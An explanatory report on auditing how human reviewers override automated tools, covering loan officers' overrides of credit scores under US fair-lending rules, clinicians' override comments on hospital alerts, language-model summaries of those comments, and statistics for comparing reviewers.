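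A rise in the override rate that is too large for chance has several possible causes. The tool may be making more errors because applicants have changed since its developers built it. Reviewers may have become better at catching errors, or less willing to trust sound recommendations. More borderline cases may be arriving. The OCC expected a temporary rise when a bank moved from human judgment to an automated score, until staff gained confidence in the new system. It also recommended keeping a record of events that might affect lending, such as a new marketing campaign or a change in strategy, and noted that many banks kept no such record. An auditor can compare monthly override rates with this record to see, for example, whether a jump in March followed a new cut-off in February. The timing suggests which cause to check first, though something else may have changed in the same month.

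The override rate can stay steady while the tool gets worse. For example, reviewers might override 5% of the tool's correct outputs throughout. If the tool's error rate doubles from 10% to 20% while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 42.5%, perhaps because they have grown used to agreeing, the override rate stays at 12.5%.

### Why people with equal scores may not be alike

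Comparing people with the same score compares like with like only if the score means the same thing for each group. For example, 100 homeowners and 100 renters might all score between 620 and 639, just below a cut-off of 640. The score leaves out rent payments and some other facts that help predict repayment. If it included them, 10 of the homeowners and 30 of the renters would clear the cut-off.

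If officers override 10 refusals in each group, and everyone they approve meets the lender's standard, the override rates at equal scores are identical. Yet the lender still turns away 20 renters who meet its standard, and no homeowners who do. If the officers read the renters' payment records and correctly approve all 30, the override rates become 10% for homeowners and 30% for renters. A comparison at equal scores would then suggest that the officers favoured renters, when they had corrected the score.

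Two contributors to the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), the final instalment in the Federal Reserve's series on mortgage scoring, gave reasons to expect such gaps. Dan Immergluck of Grand Valley State University pointed to scores that left out rent and scores that penalized borrowing from finance companies, which some minority applicants did more often. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of community groups, added that predatory lenders often failed to report their customers' good payment records to credit bureaus. Both men advocated wider access to credit. Credit scores have changed since 2003, but the mechanisms they described would still produce the problem wherever they operate.

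Staff can also distort a score before the tool calculates it. Bailey's article for the FDIC describes a hypothetical lender that credits white applicants with all their years in the same field, but Hispanic applicants only with their years in their present job. If a Hispanic applicant and a white applicant both scored 630, the Hispanic applicant would have the stronger record. An auditor who compared overrides at equal scores would be using scores that the discrimination had already altered.

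The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for bank examiners, describes a test that compares 50 refused applicants from a legally protected group, all with scores slightly below the cut-off, with 50 approved applicants from a comparison group with scores slightly above it. Examiners check whether staff described the applicants' qualifications in the same way and offered them the same help.

Under the handbook, examiners typically need not ask whether scores bought from credit bureaus are accurate. They check whether people with the same score received the same treatment. Bailey's reason for a similar rule at the FDIC was that lenders do not build bureau scores or enter the data, and that public information confirms the scores use no protected characteristic or close proxy. This limit is sensible for an examiner judging a bank's conduct, but it makes the method unsuitable for judging the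 score. To do that, an auditor would need to know how often people with the same score repay in each group, and lenders have repayment records only for people who got loans.

### What fair-lending examiners look for

US examiners use overrides mainly as evidence about a lender's staff. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act forbid lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. Courts have recognised two forms of unlawful discrimination under these laws. *Disparate treatment* means treating similar applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral policy that falls more heavily on a protected group, when the policy serves no business need or the lender could meet that need in a less harmful way. Disparate treatment corresponds to the complaint that similar cases are treated differently,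 and disparate impact is closer to the complaint about unequal errors, although a gap in outcomes was never enough by itself to prove a violation.

The OCC's handbook lists a relatively high percentage of overrides as a risk factor, along with a lack of clear guidance on when officers may make them and poor file documentation. Examiners ask the bank how many low-side and high-side overrides it made, who had the authority to make them and whether any cut-off changed. In loan pricing, a high-side override means the borrower paid more than the bank's policy indicated, and a low-side override means the borrower paid less.

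A preliminary statistical analysis then shows whether the bank used overrides at similar rates for the protected and comparison groups, and whether it applied them consistently to applicants with similar characteristics. If the pattern raises concerns, the agency's economists may build a statistical model. Examiners can instead compare the files by hand if the guidelines are simple, the decisions are well documented and there are not too many loans.

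For low-side overrides, examiners look at why officers approved applicants in the comparison group, then search for refused applicants in the protected group to whom the same reason applied. If an officer approved a white applicant who scored 605 because he kept large deposits at the bank, examiners look for refused black applicants with large deposits and scores of 605 or higher. For high-side overrides, they start with the reason for refusing a black applicant with a passing score, then look for approved white applicants with the same weakness and an equal or lower score.

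This is stronger evidence than a gap in override rates because it accounts for differences in case mix file by file. The bank can still answer it, for example by showing that its officers are inconsistent with applicants from every group. The OCC tells examiners to find no violation if similar applicants from the protected group received the favourable treatment about as often and to a comparable degree. It also tells them to warn the bank that random decisions create a risk of future discrimination.

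Override rates also depend on which decisions the bank counts as its own. Immergluck warned that a lender could "outsource" discriminatory overrides to mortgage brokers, who would decide which applicants to help before the lender saw them. The lender's log might then contain almost no overrides. In the same San Francisco Fed collection, Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank described a weekly second review of every mortgage the bank had denied to a minority applicant. If other applicants do not get a second review, this policy should raise the low-side override rate for minority applicants even when the score is equally accurate for everyone and the officers are unbiased.

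### How many overrides are too many

Regulators have also used the override rate as a sign of problems with the tool. The Federal Reserve series interpreted frequent overrides as a mismatch between score and policy. US bank regulators later wrote in their 2011 guidance on model risk, republished by the FDIC (2024), that overrides indicate that a model has limitations or is not performing as intended. According to the guidance, a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model's results, is "often a sign" that the model needs revision.

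The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates' *Input and Output Overrides* requires an institution to recalibrate or replace any model that its staff override frequently and materially.

The OCC's 1997 bulletin was more cautious. It told banks to set maximum override rates but named no level that would be excessive in every case. A reasonable rate depended on the type of loan, whether the score advised an underwriter or made the decision, and how recently the bank had adopted it. The override equation supports this caution. Group C has a much higher override rate than group B, but the tool is wrong for only 10% of group C and for 30% of group B. With rates like these, a bank that first redeveloped the model its staff overrode most would start with the more accurate one.

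Checking whether overrides improve results is a better test than the override rate alone, because it uses evidence from outside the log. If borrowers whom loan officers approved despite scores below the cut-off repay as reliably as those with scores just above it, the officers probably have information that the score leaves out. Without such evidence, a high override rate may only mean that staff dislike the tool.

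### What changed in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have since withdrawn much of this framework. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from the consumer-law organisation NCLC, reports that Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies on 23 April 2025 to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The OCC removed references to disparate impact from its handbook on 14 July. *AI, Executive Order Raise New Questions for Fair Lending Compliance* (Alix, 2025) reported that the FDIC followed in August and that the Federal Reserve had made no similar statement by early September.

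The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then changed the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its final rule of 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, removed the "effects test", the regulation's basis for disparate-impact claims. The bureau argued that the Act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, does not permit such a test. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, called the rule "an open invitation" to discriminate. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that lawyers were unsure whether courts would accept the bureau's reading.

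These changes affect override comparisons less than tests of the score, because the comparisons are used to detect disparate treatment, which remains unlawful. Even the older interagency procedures did not direct examiners to plan examinations around disparate impact. However, the CFPB may use override comparisons less. A gap in override rates is indirect evidence, and according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress that it was now concentrating on direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

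The larger loss is scrutiny of the tool itself. Comparisons at equal scores cannot detect bias in the score, whereas a disparate-impact review let an examiner ask whether the score's variables disadvantaged a group without good reason. Under the revised handbook, a bank could apply a score with that flaw in the same way to everyone and pass every override test.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that disparate-impact claims against mortgage lenders remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, so the CFPB's rule change matters most for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. State laws also still apply. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged, among other things, that its use of average default rates at applicants' schools disadvantaged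 Black and Hispanic students. Earnest denied the allegations. Comparing overrides at equal scores would not have tested this claim, because it concerned an input to the model.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance, which advised that frequent overrides are often a sign of a faulty model. The new guidance does not discuss overrides, but it still recommends that banks compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and use feedback from the people who work with it. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, but the OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks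 use such systems.

The OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on the same day, including the formulas for low-side and high-side override rates. In its fair-lending handbook, the OCC still defines both kinds of override and tells examiners to request the counts. Banks can still calculate the rates, but the regulators no longer ask them to analyse the rates in their joint guidance on model risk.

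## What reviewers' written reasons reveal

Reviewers' written reasons can sometimes show whether they are correcting a faulty tool or ignoring a sound one, which an override rate cannot. Hospitals have the most experience with such reasons, because their record systems constantly interrupt clinicians with alerts and often let them explain why they overrode one. By reading these explanations, hospitals have found software faults that no one had reported.

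### Why clinicians override most alerts

An alert is a message that appears when a patient's record meets certain conditions, such as a warning when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy to it. The doctor overrides the warning by going ahead with the order. A clinician must respond to an interruptive alert before continuing, while a passive alert only appears on the page.

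Clinicians override most of the alerts they see. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found override rates between 46% and 96%. The share of overrides that expert assessors judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

Simple alert rules fire for many patients who are in no danger. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two hospitals in Riyadh where almost 80% of alerts warned that one drug duplicated another. A doctor prescribing nine milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could trigger several duplication warnings for one correct dose. Clinicians who see enough of these warnings may stop reading alerts altogether, which is known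 as alert fatigue.

Clinicians may also override an alert and later follow its advice. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined a randomised trial of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode the alert 60% of the time. But doctors who received it placed orders in line with its advice for 50% of patients, compared with 35% for doctors who did not. Some had apparently dismissed the message and then ordered the treatment elsewhere in the record.

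Most hospital alerts are based on rules that people wrote, such as "warn if the patient takes digoxin and potassium is below 3.0". An auditor can therefore check whether an alert worked as its rule specifies.

### "Cranky comments"

A student researcher reading override records at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, noticed that some clinicians sounded exasperated. Their complaints led staff to several broken alerts. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) then tested whether comments could be used to find such faults systematically.

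Aaron and her colleagues collected every rule-based alert that clinicians at the group saw between May 2015 and March 2017. The alerts came from 282 rules, of which 120 had at least ten override comments. Aaron read a random sample of up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. She classed a rule as broken if at least one alert had fired contrary to its stated logic, and as improvable if the logic worked as written but did not account for an important fact in the chart. A second researcher reviewed each classification, and the two settled any disagreements.

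Of the 120 rules examined, 62 were classed as broken, 13 as improvable and 45 as having no fault. The 75 faulty rules made up 62.5% of those examined and 27% of all the rules in use. The 27% may be too low, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with few or no comments. But a single misfire was enough to class a rule as broken, so the 62 may include some that rarely went wrong.

The comments often pointed to the cause. The digoxin rule was meant to warn of low or missing potassium results, but one doctor wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3". The investigators found that the alert fired whenever the potassium field contained text, such as a laboratory's note that a blood sample had spoiled. After the hospital corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended beta blockers to heart patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug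 database listed carvedilol in a separate class. One clinician wrote, "He is on beta blocker!" A third rule recommended blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, including those who used it only as eye drops.

Reading thousands of comments takes time, so the researchers also tried three ways of ranking the rules to put the faulty ones first. The first divided the number of comments on a rule by the number of times its alert fired. The second calculated the share of each rule's comments that contained any item from a list of words, phrases and punctuation suggesting irritation. The third used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program. Aaron labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and the program learned which words and word pairs were more common in each group. It then estimated which label best fitted each remaining comment, treating the words as independent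 clues.

| Ranking | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Comment frequency | 8 | 49% |
| Irritated words | 16 | 72% |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 17 | 74% |
| Random order, on average | 12.5 | 50% |

The paper gives 12.3 for random order, but 75 faulty rules among 120 is 12.5 in every 20. Either way, ranking by comment frequency did worse than chance at the top of the list, the part a busy team would read. Over the whole list, it did about as well as chance. One likely explanation is that clinicians also comment on sound alerts, for example to record why a particular patient is an exception.

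The other two rankings did well partly because of how the researchers looked for faults. They followed up comments, so they were more likely to investigate a rule closely if its comments sounded like complaints. They acknowledged that the rankings predicted which rules someone would investigate, and predicted faults only indirectly. The hospital chose the word list over the classifier, which had taken much more work and put only one more faulty rule in the top 20. It began emailing each day's comments to the team that maintained the alerts, with the cranky ones highlighted.

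Reviewers' comments can expose faults that monitoring alert counts would miss, because a rule that has been broken since its first day may still fire at a steady rate.

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes daily comment reviews at the same group, by then called Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The two received 623,270 override comments between January 2019 and June 2022. In one, a clinician wrote that a patient had "already received beta blocker" before heart surgery. The alert's list of beta blockers was again missing carvedilol, and adding it cut the alert's firings by 97%. At a small community hospital, an alert kept prompting doctors to assign patients to a "primary team", although the hospital had no such teams.

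Comments can also be misleading about what is wrong. When one of the organisations introduced alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, clinicians complained that their patients did not have it. The team concluded that the main problem was the message, which did not explain why the alert had fired. After the team added the patient's risk factors and test results to the message, clinicians seemed to find the alerts more helpful, though the alerts fired as often as before.

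These methods only partly apply to models that learn from data. A potassium result of 4.3 proves that the digoxin rule misfired, but a comment that a patient looks well is much weaker evidence against a learned model's risk score, since a single case rarely proves a prediction wrong. A learned model also has no written logic for its alert to contradict. Comments could still reveal, much as they do for rules, that a model received wrong or missing data, or that a hospital showed its output to the wrong person or at the wrong time. Rubins and colleagues left predictive models out of their study because neither organisation had yet set up an equivalent way to collect feedback on them.

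### More overrides without a broken rule

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, from January to June 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of the eleven had steady trends, and clinicians overrode them 95% of the time on average.

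The researchers showed these eight alerts to a panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technical staff, who attributed four to regulatory requirements, three to poor design and one to overlapping workflows. For example, an alert asking for confirmation of a patient's home medicines was overridden 99% of the time. It fired when physicians opened the medication list before pharmacists had finished their part of the check. An alert that exists to satisfy a regulator may stay in place however often clinicians dismiss it, so its override rate is poor evidence that it has malfunctioned. But the panel's opinions were quick, and the researchers did not test them against individual cases.

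Overrides of the other three alerts rose sharply during the study. One warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to make up almost 10% of all overridden alerts. The panel was not familiar with the alert, so the researchers assembled two groups to investigate. The technical group found no error in the alert's logic and no change to it during the study.

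Interviews with clinical staff and managers suggested several causes. Around the time of the jump, Mayo had replaced its universal COVID-19 mask requirement with one that applied only around high-risk patients. The alert's designers originally meant it for infection-control administrators, but a later version interrupted bedside nurses, who felt that monitoring isolation was not their job. Many nurses at the site were also new, and its patients and infection rules were unusually complex.

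The end of universal masking fits the timing, but it applied across the organisation, so it cannot by itself explain why one site had most of the overrides. The interviews do not show how much each cause contributed. The researchers recommended sending the alert only to the administrators, without interrupting them. The code had no error, so searching it for faulty logic would not have explained the jump in overrides.

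A high override rate would not have identified a faulty alert in this setting either. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes a new alert that fired 1,866 times in five days. Clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time, which is lower than the average override rate for Mayo's eight steady alerts. The hospital withdrew it within ten days, after complaints that it disrupted work and might be malfunctioning.

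### Menus and free text

Comments are useful only if clinicians write something meaningful, and in the Riyadh hospitals they rarely did. Between June 2015 and December 2017, doctors there overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software made them choose a reason from a menu and then offered a box for free text. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.4%, neither of which explains why they overrode the alert.

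Doctors wrote free text for only 13,461 overrides, and 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Roughly one override in a thousand had an intelligible comment. A hospital with records like these would be unlikely to repeat the Boston study successfully.

However, a doctor may have had a good reason without recording it. In Alsaidan and colleagues' study, two assessors checked 307 overridden alerts against patients' records and judged 79% of the overrides appropriate. The sample included similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicate warnings were far more common in practice. Weighting the types by how often doctors overrode them raises the figure to about 87%. Allergy warnings were the worrying exception, with only 16 of 37 overrides judged appropriate for alerts about newly recorded allergies.

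Menus make override reasons easy to count, but someone has to choose the options in advance. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) compared menus at ten US sites and found 177 different reasons, with 3 to 100 at each site. Many sites offered reasons unrelated to drug interactions. Counts from two hospitals with such different menus may not be comparable.

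A reason chosen from a menu can also be less informative than it sounds. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care. The most common reason, at 44%, was "will monitor as recommended". An auditor would have to look for later blood tests to see whether the doctor kept that promise. Doctors chose "other" 98 times but explained why in only 18 of those cases.

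Samal and colleagues' trial collected override reasons through both a menu and free text. Doctors who overrode the blood-pressure alert most often chose menu options saying that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss treatment with the patient. These choices suggest that the doctors were careful and needed more time. The 98 free-text comments explain why more clearly. The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the chart and blocked further work until the doctor responded. One doctor wrote, "Never met him yet". Others said that a specialist was managing the patient's condition. The menu had no option for an alert that came too early or went to the wrong person.

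The form may also have affected the answers, since doctors who chose "remind me next visit" did not have to give a reason, and 15% of alerts ended that way.

Written comments can show that reviewers dispute a tool's goal. *When Nudges Don't Budge* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2025) studied alerts at NYU Langone Health that encouraged doctors to reduce diabetes medication in older patients, following a national guideline. Strict blood sugar control can cause dangerous lows in older people. Doctors acted through only 82 of 67,412 alerts and left 779 comments. The most common theme was disagreement with the guideline, which appeared in 308 comments. These doctors often said that the patient was doing well and had no symptoms of low blood sugar. In another 203 comments, doctors said that the alert came at the wrong point in the patient's care, for instance because another doctor managed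 the diabetes.

The 308 objections matter to an auditor looking for misalignment because they concern the recommendation's purpose. But they do not show that the purpose is wrong, since the guideline aims to prevent future harm and a patient who feels well today may still be at risk.

### Software that reads the comments

Rubins and colleagues in Boston spent about an hour each working day reading override comments, and another half hour looking into the difficult ones. Smaller hospitals may not be able to spare the staff, so researchers have tried language models for this work.

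In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise the reasons given for each of eight alerts at Vanderbilt, drawing on 3,919 comments. Two physicians wrote their own summaries of the same comments. Five experts rated all the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. GPT-4 scored higher for completeness, at 3.4 against 2.7, and about the same for clarity and accuracy. For usefulness it scored 4.0 against 3.9, a difference that missed the study's own threshold for significance, although the abstract reports it as significant.

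The physicians sometimes overlooked or misread comments. Several clinicians had dismissed an alert about blood clots because the patient was "ambulatory", meaning able to walk, but one physician took the word to mean an outpatient clinic. GPT-4 interpreted the word correctly, but some of its categories, such as "specific medical circumstances", were too vague to act on. The researchers estimated that summarising a year of Vanderbilt's comments would cost $8.17. They did not test whether the summaries led anyone to improve an alert.

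Summaries of common themes could also leave out the most useful comments. A single comment led Rubins and colleagues to the missing carvedilol, and a summary of hundreds might have omitted it. To reduce this risk, an auditor could ask the model to flag individual comments that contradict the facts stated in an alert, then check those comments against the charts.

The most recent of these studies, *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data* (Jeong, Smith and colleagues, 2025), used comments on alerts from a Stanford Hospital score that estimates which patients are likely to deteriorate. GPT-5 and a human coder separately sorted 560 comments into categories. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.76 for comments on why patients were deteriorating and 0.78 for comments on what staff did about it.

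These results depended on careful preparation. In an initial test with a basic prompt, agreement on staff actions was 0.42. It rose to 0.73 when the researchers specified the model's role and the source of the comments. Before the final run, they also had the model and the coder discuss their disagreements on a fifth of the comments. The final figures appear to include that fifth, so agreement on new comments might be lower. The comments described patients and their care, so the study shows that a language model can sort short clinical notes, but not that it can find faults in a predictive score.

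### Why reasons rarely reveal group bias

The faults that reviewers report in their comments are usually visible in a single case. A clinician can see that a potassium result is normal or that an alert has reached the wrong doctor. Bias between groups is a difference in how often something happens, so a clinician treating one patient cannot see it.

Suppose a vaccination alert ignores records from a community clinic that mostly serves recent immigrants. Doctors would keep correctly writing "already vaccinated" in their comments. They would have no reason to mention immigration, and many would not know where the patient got the vaccine. An auditor could learn from the comments that the alert was missing some vaccinations, but would have to link them to information about the patients to discover that it failed immigrants more often.

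Reviewers' own bias is even less likely to appear in their reasons. A doctor might write "unlikely to attend follow-up" about poor patients but assume that better-off patients with the same history will attend. Each comment would look like ordinary clinical judgment. Override comments also leave out cases where a rule should have fired but didn't, because there was no alert to override. If a rule misses one group's symptoms, the comments will be about the patients it did flag.

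Written comments may also underrepresent some patients. In the NYU study, the odds that a doctor commented on an alert were 41% lower for female patients than for male patients, and also much lower for socially vulnerable patients. Only 82 of 365 clinicians left any comments, so the habits of a few may explain much of the difference. Even so, a hospital that used these comments to choose what to fix would hear less about problems affecting women.

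Researchers who look for group differences therefore compare rates. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* found no significant link between a patient's race or ethnicity and whether clinicians acted on an alert, once the analysis accounted for which alert it was and who received it. *Mitigation of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Chlamydia and Gonorrhea Testing* (2025) found that Black patients had about twice the odds of white patients of being tested before the hospitals introduced an alert. The gap remained with an alert aimed at selected patients. When the hospitals switched to offering everyone a test, the gap disappeared among patients for whom the alert fired.

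Once a comparison finds a gap, the reviewers' comments can help explain it. In the vaccination example, an auditor who noticed that doctors overrode the alert unusually often for immigrants could read the doctors' comments on those overrides, see "already vaccinated" repeatedly, and trace the missing records to the clinic.

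## Comparing reviewers with one another

Since reviewers' written reasons seldom reveal their own biases, an auditor can instead compare what different reviewers do with similar cases. This *reviewer-pattern audit* can find patterns that no single case shows, such as a loan officer who reverses refusals twice as often as the colleague at the next desk. It has five steps:

1. Assign cases to reviewers at random, or adjust for the differences between their cases.
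2. Calculate each reviewer's override rate, separately for each direction and each group of applicants.
3. Work out how much of the spread between reviewers could be chance.
4. Have a second reviewer decide a sample of the cases without seeing the first decision.
5. Look at how many reviewers override, in which cases and in which direction, and ask what could have produced that pattern.

### Giving reviewers comparable cases

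If a lender assigns applications at random, every officer gets roughly the same mix of strong and weak files. Any difference in override rates that is too large to be chance must then come from the officers or their working conditions. Random assignment also balances facts missing from the log, which no later adjustment can do.

Few organisations assign cases purely at random. In *Leniency Designs*, a manual for economists who study officials' decisions, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) note that assignment is often as good as random within a smaller pool. The US Patent Office, for example, sends each application to a unit of examiners who specialise in its technology. The choice of examiner within the unit is effectively random, given who works there at the time. They therefore measure an examiner's leniency relative to others who could have handled the same application. An examiner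 who grants 70% of applications is strict in a unit that grants 80%, even if the office as a whole grants 60%. A lender could compare officers within the same branch and month.

Auditors should check claims of random assignment by comparing reviewers' cases on facts that were fixed before the reviewers received them. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) did this for judges in Philadelphia. Comparing judges who sat in the same courtroom in the same month kept about 64% of the cases usable, but the cases differed between judges far more than they would under random assignment. Comparing only cases from the same courtroom and day, with the same kind of legal representation, removed most of the imbalance but left less than a third of the cases, typically in groups of three. The paper therefore treats differences between judges as evidence about how courtrooms work and does not attribute them to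 the judges alone.

When the assignment of cases is far from random, the auditor has to adjust for case mix, which can matter a great deal. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 4% of the warnings in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. But they overrode 60% of warnings for patients who had taken such a drug before, and only about 4% for everyone else. If most rheumatology patients had taken these painkillers before, much of the gap between the specialties would be due to differences between patients rather than between clinicians.

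An auditor can also apply the correction by score band to a single reviewer, by calculating how many overrides colleagues would have made in the same cases. If an officer handles 200 borderline cases and 300 clear ones, and colleagues override 30% of borderline cases and 5% of clear ones, the expected number is 75. An officer who made 80 overrides has a rate of 16%, which may look high next to an office average of 12% but is close to normal for his mix of cases.

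### Separating chance from real differences

Suppose a lender has 40 officers who have each handled 500 comparable cases, with an average override rate of 12%. Even if all 40 had exactly the same tendency to override, their recorded rates would differ by luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that luck, is:

√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 500) = 0.0145, or about 1.5 percentage points

If nobody is doing anything unusual, about 95% of the officers should fall within two standard errors of the average, or between roughly 9% and 15%. About two of the 40 will still fall outside that range.

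The range widens quickly when the auditor splits the cases by direction and group. If only 50 of an officer's 500 cases are renters whom the tool recommended refusing, chance alone could put the override rate for those cases anywhere from about 3% to 21%. The auditor may need several years of files to find out whether one officer treats renters differently.

To estimate how much the officers really differ, the auditor subtracts the luck from the observed spread. Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, gives the calculation:

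real variance = average of [(reviewer's rate − average rate)² − (standard error)²]

If the standard deviation of the 40 recorded rates is 3.3 points, the real variance is 3.3² − 1.45², or about 8.8, which gives a real standard deviation of about 3 points. A result near zero would mean that chance could explain the whole spread.

The same quantities help with reviewers who have handled few cases. An officer who has overridden about a quarter of only 30 recommendations may be unusual, or may have had an odd month. *Shrinkage* pulls the officer's rate towards the average for all reviewers, and pulls harder when there is less evidence about that officer:

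shrunk rate = *w* × reviewer's rate + (1 − *w*) × average rate

*w* = σ² ÷ (σ² + *s*²)

Here σ is the real standard deviation between reviewers and *s* is the standard error of this reviewer's rate. With 30 cases, *s* is about 5.9 points, calculated from the average rate of 12% because a rate from 30 cases is too unreliable to use for this. With σ at 3 points, *w* is 9 ÷ (9 + 35.2), or about 0.20. The officer's 25% shrinks to 0.20 × 25% + 0.80 × 12%, or about 14.6%. An officer who overrode 25% of 500 recommendations would have a *w* of 0.81 and a shrunk rate of 22.5%.

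Shrinkage reduces the total error across all reviewers, but Walters points out that it can make the estimate worse for those who are far from the average. If the officer with 30 cases does tend to override a quarter of recommendations, the estimate of 14.6% is too low. A lender can use shrunk rates to decide whose files to read first, but shouldn't use them to clear anyone.

The simple formula also assumes that a reviewer's caseload is unrelated to their tendency to override. If new officers have handled few cases and also override more than others, the formula will pull their rates too far down, and it would be better to shrink them towards the average for new officers. The lender also should not use shrunk rates to show how much its officers differ, because they understate the differences. If all 40 officers had 30 cases each and their true rates had a standard deviation of 3 points, their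 recorded rates would have a standard deviation of about 6.6 points and their shrunk rates about 1.4.

### Blind second review

A high override rate that remains after these checks shows that an officer decides differently from colleagues, but not that the officer decides badly. The auditor can learn more by drawing a random sample of the officer's cases, including those where the officer accepted the recommendation, and asking a second reviewer to decide them afresh. If the second reviewer also approves most of the applicants whom the officer approved against the recommendation, the officer may have had an unusual run of files or may be reading them more carefully than colleagues do.

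The second reviewer should not see the first decision, because people tend to defer to colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied second readers of mammograms who were first given an opinion from either a person or an AI system. When that opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI than if it came from a person. Second reviewers might therefore correct fewer mistakes when they know that a colleague made the first decision.

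An auditor could also hide the tool's recommendation for half the sample and compare the two halves, because reviewers who see the same recommendation can agree by copying the same mistake. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, agreement between readers rose from 26% to 72% when they had the AI's help. Much of this was real improvement, since the readers also became more accurate. But they followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in 76% of those where it raised a false alarm.

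The percentage of cases on which reviewers agree can be misleading when overrides are rare. Two officers who each overrode 12% of recommendations by rolling dice would still agree on 79% of cases, mostly because both accepted. Auditors therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two officers agreed on 85% of cases, their kappa would be (0.85 − 0.79) ÷ (1 − 0.79), or only about 0.29 out of a possible 1.

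### Noise audits

An organisation can avoid the problem of case mix by giving the same cases to many reviewers, who decide them independently. This is a noise audit, and *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation, as when two doctors give different diagnoses to identical patients.

Their best-known example is an insurance company. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a strategy+business review of the book, reports that the median difference between two underwriters' prices for identical policies was 55% of the two prices' average, roughly the gap between quotes of $725 and $1,275. The median difference between claims adjusters' assessments of identical claims was 43%. When the authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%. Kahneman said in *Expert Perspectives*, an interview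 with Contagious, that the insurer's executives had not known about the problem.

*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book's ideas to cancer treatment, gives its formula for the two components of noise:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

*Level noise* is the difference between reviewers' averages. If one officer overrides 20% of recommendations and another overrides 5% in comparable cases, comparing their override rates will reveal it. *Pattern noise* is the difference in how reviewers respond to particular cases. Two officers might both override 12% of recommendations, although one forgives old defaults and the other forgives short job histories. An applicant with an old default would have a better chance with the first officer, but an auditor who compared only override rates would miss this. Part of pattern noise is *occasion noise*, in which the same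 person decides differently on different days. Auditors can measure it by giving a reviewer the same case twice without saying so.

Reviewers can differ widely before a tool offers any advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that doctors given identical simulated patients varied widely in the doses they first prescribed. The doctors then saw an AI recommendation and changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials. When first choices differ this much, the same recommendation can match what one doctor already intended and contradict another. Some of the variation in override rates may therefore come from differences between reviewers that existed before they used the tool.

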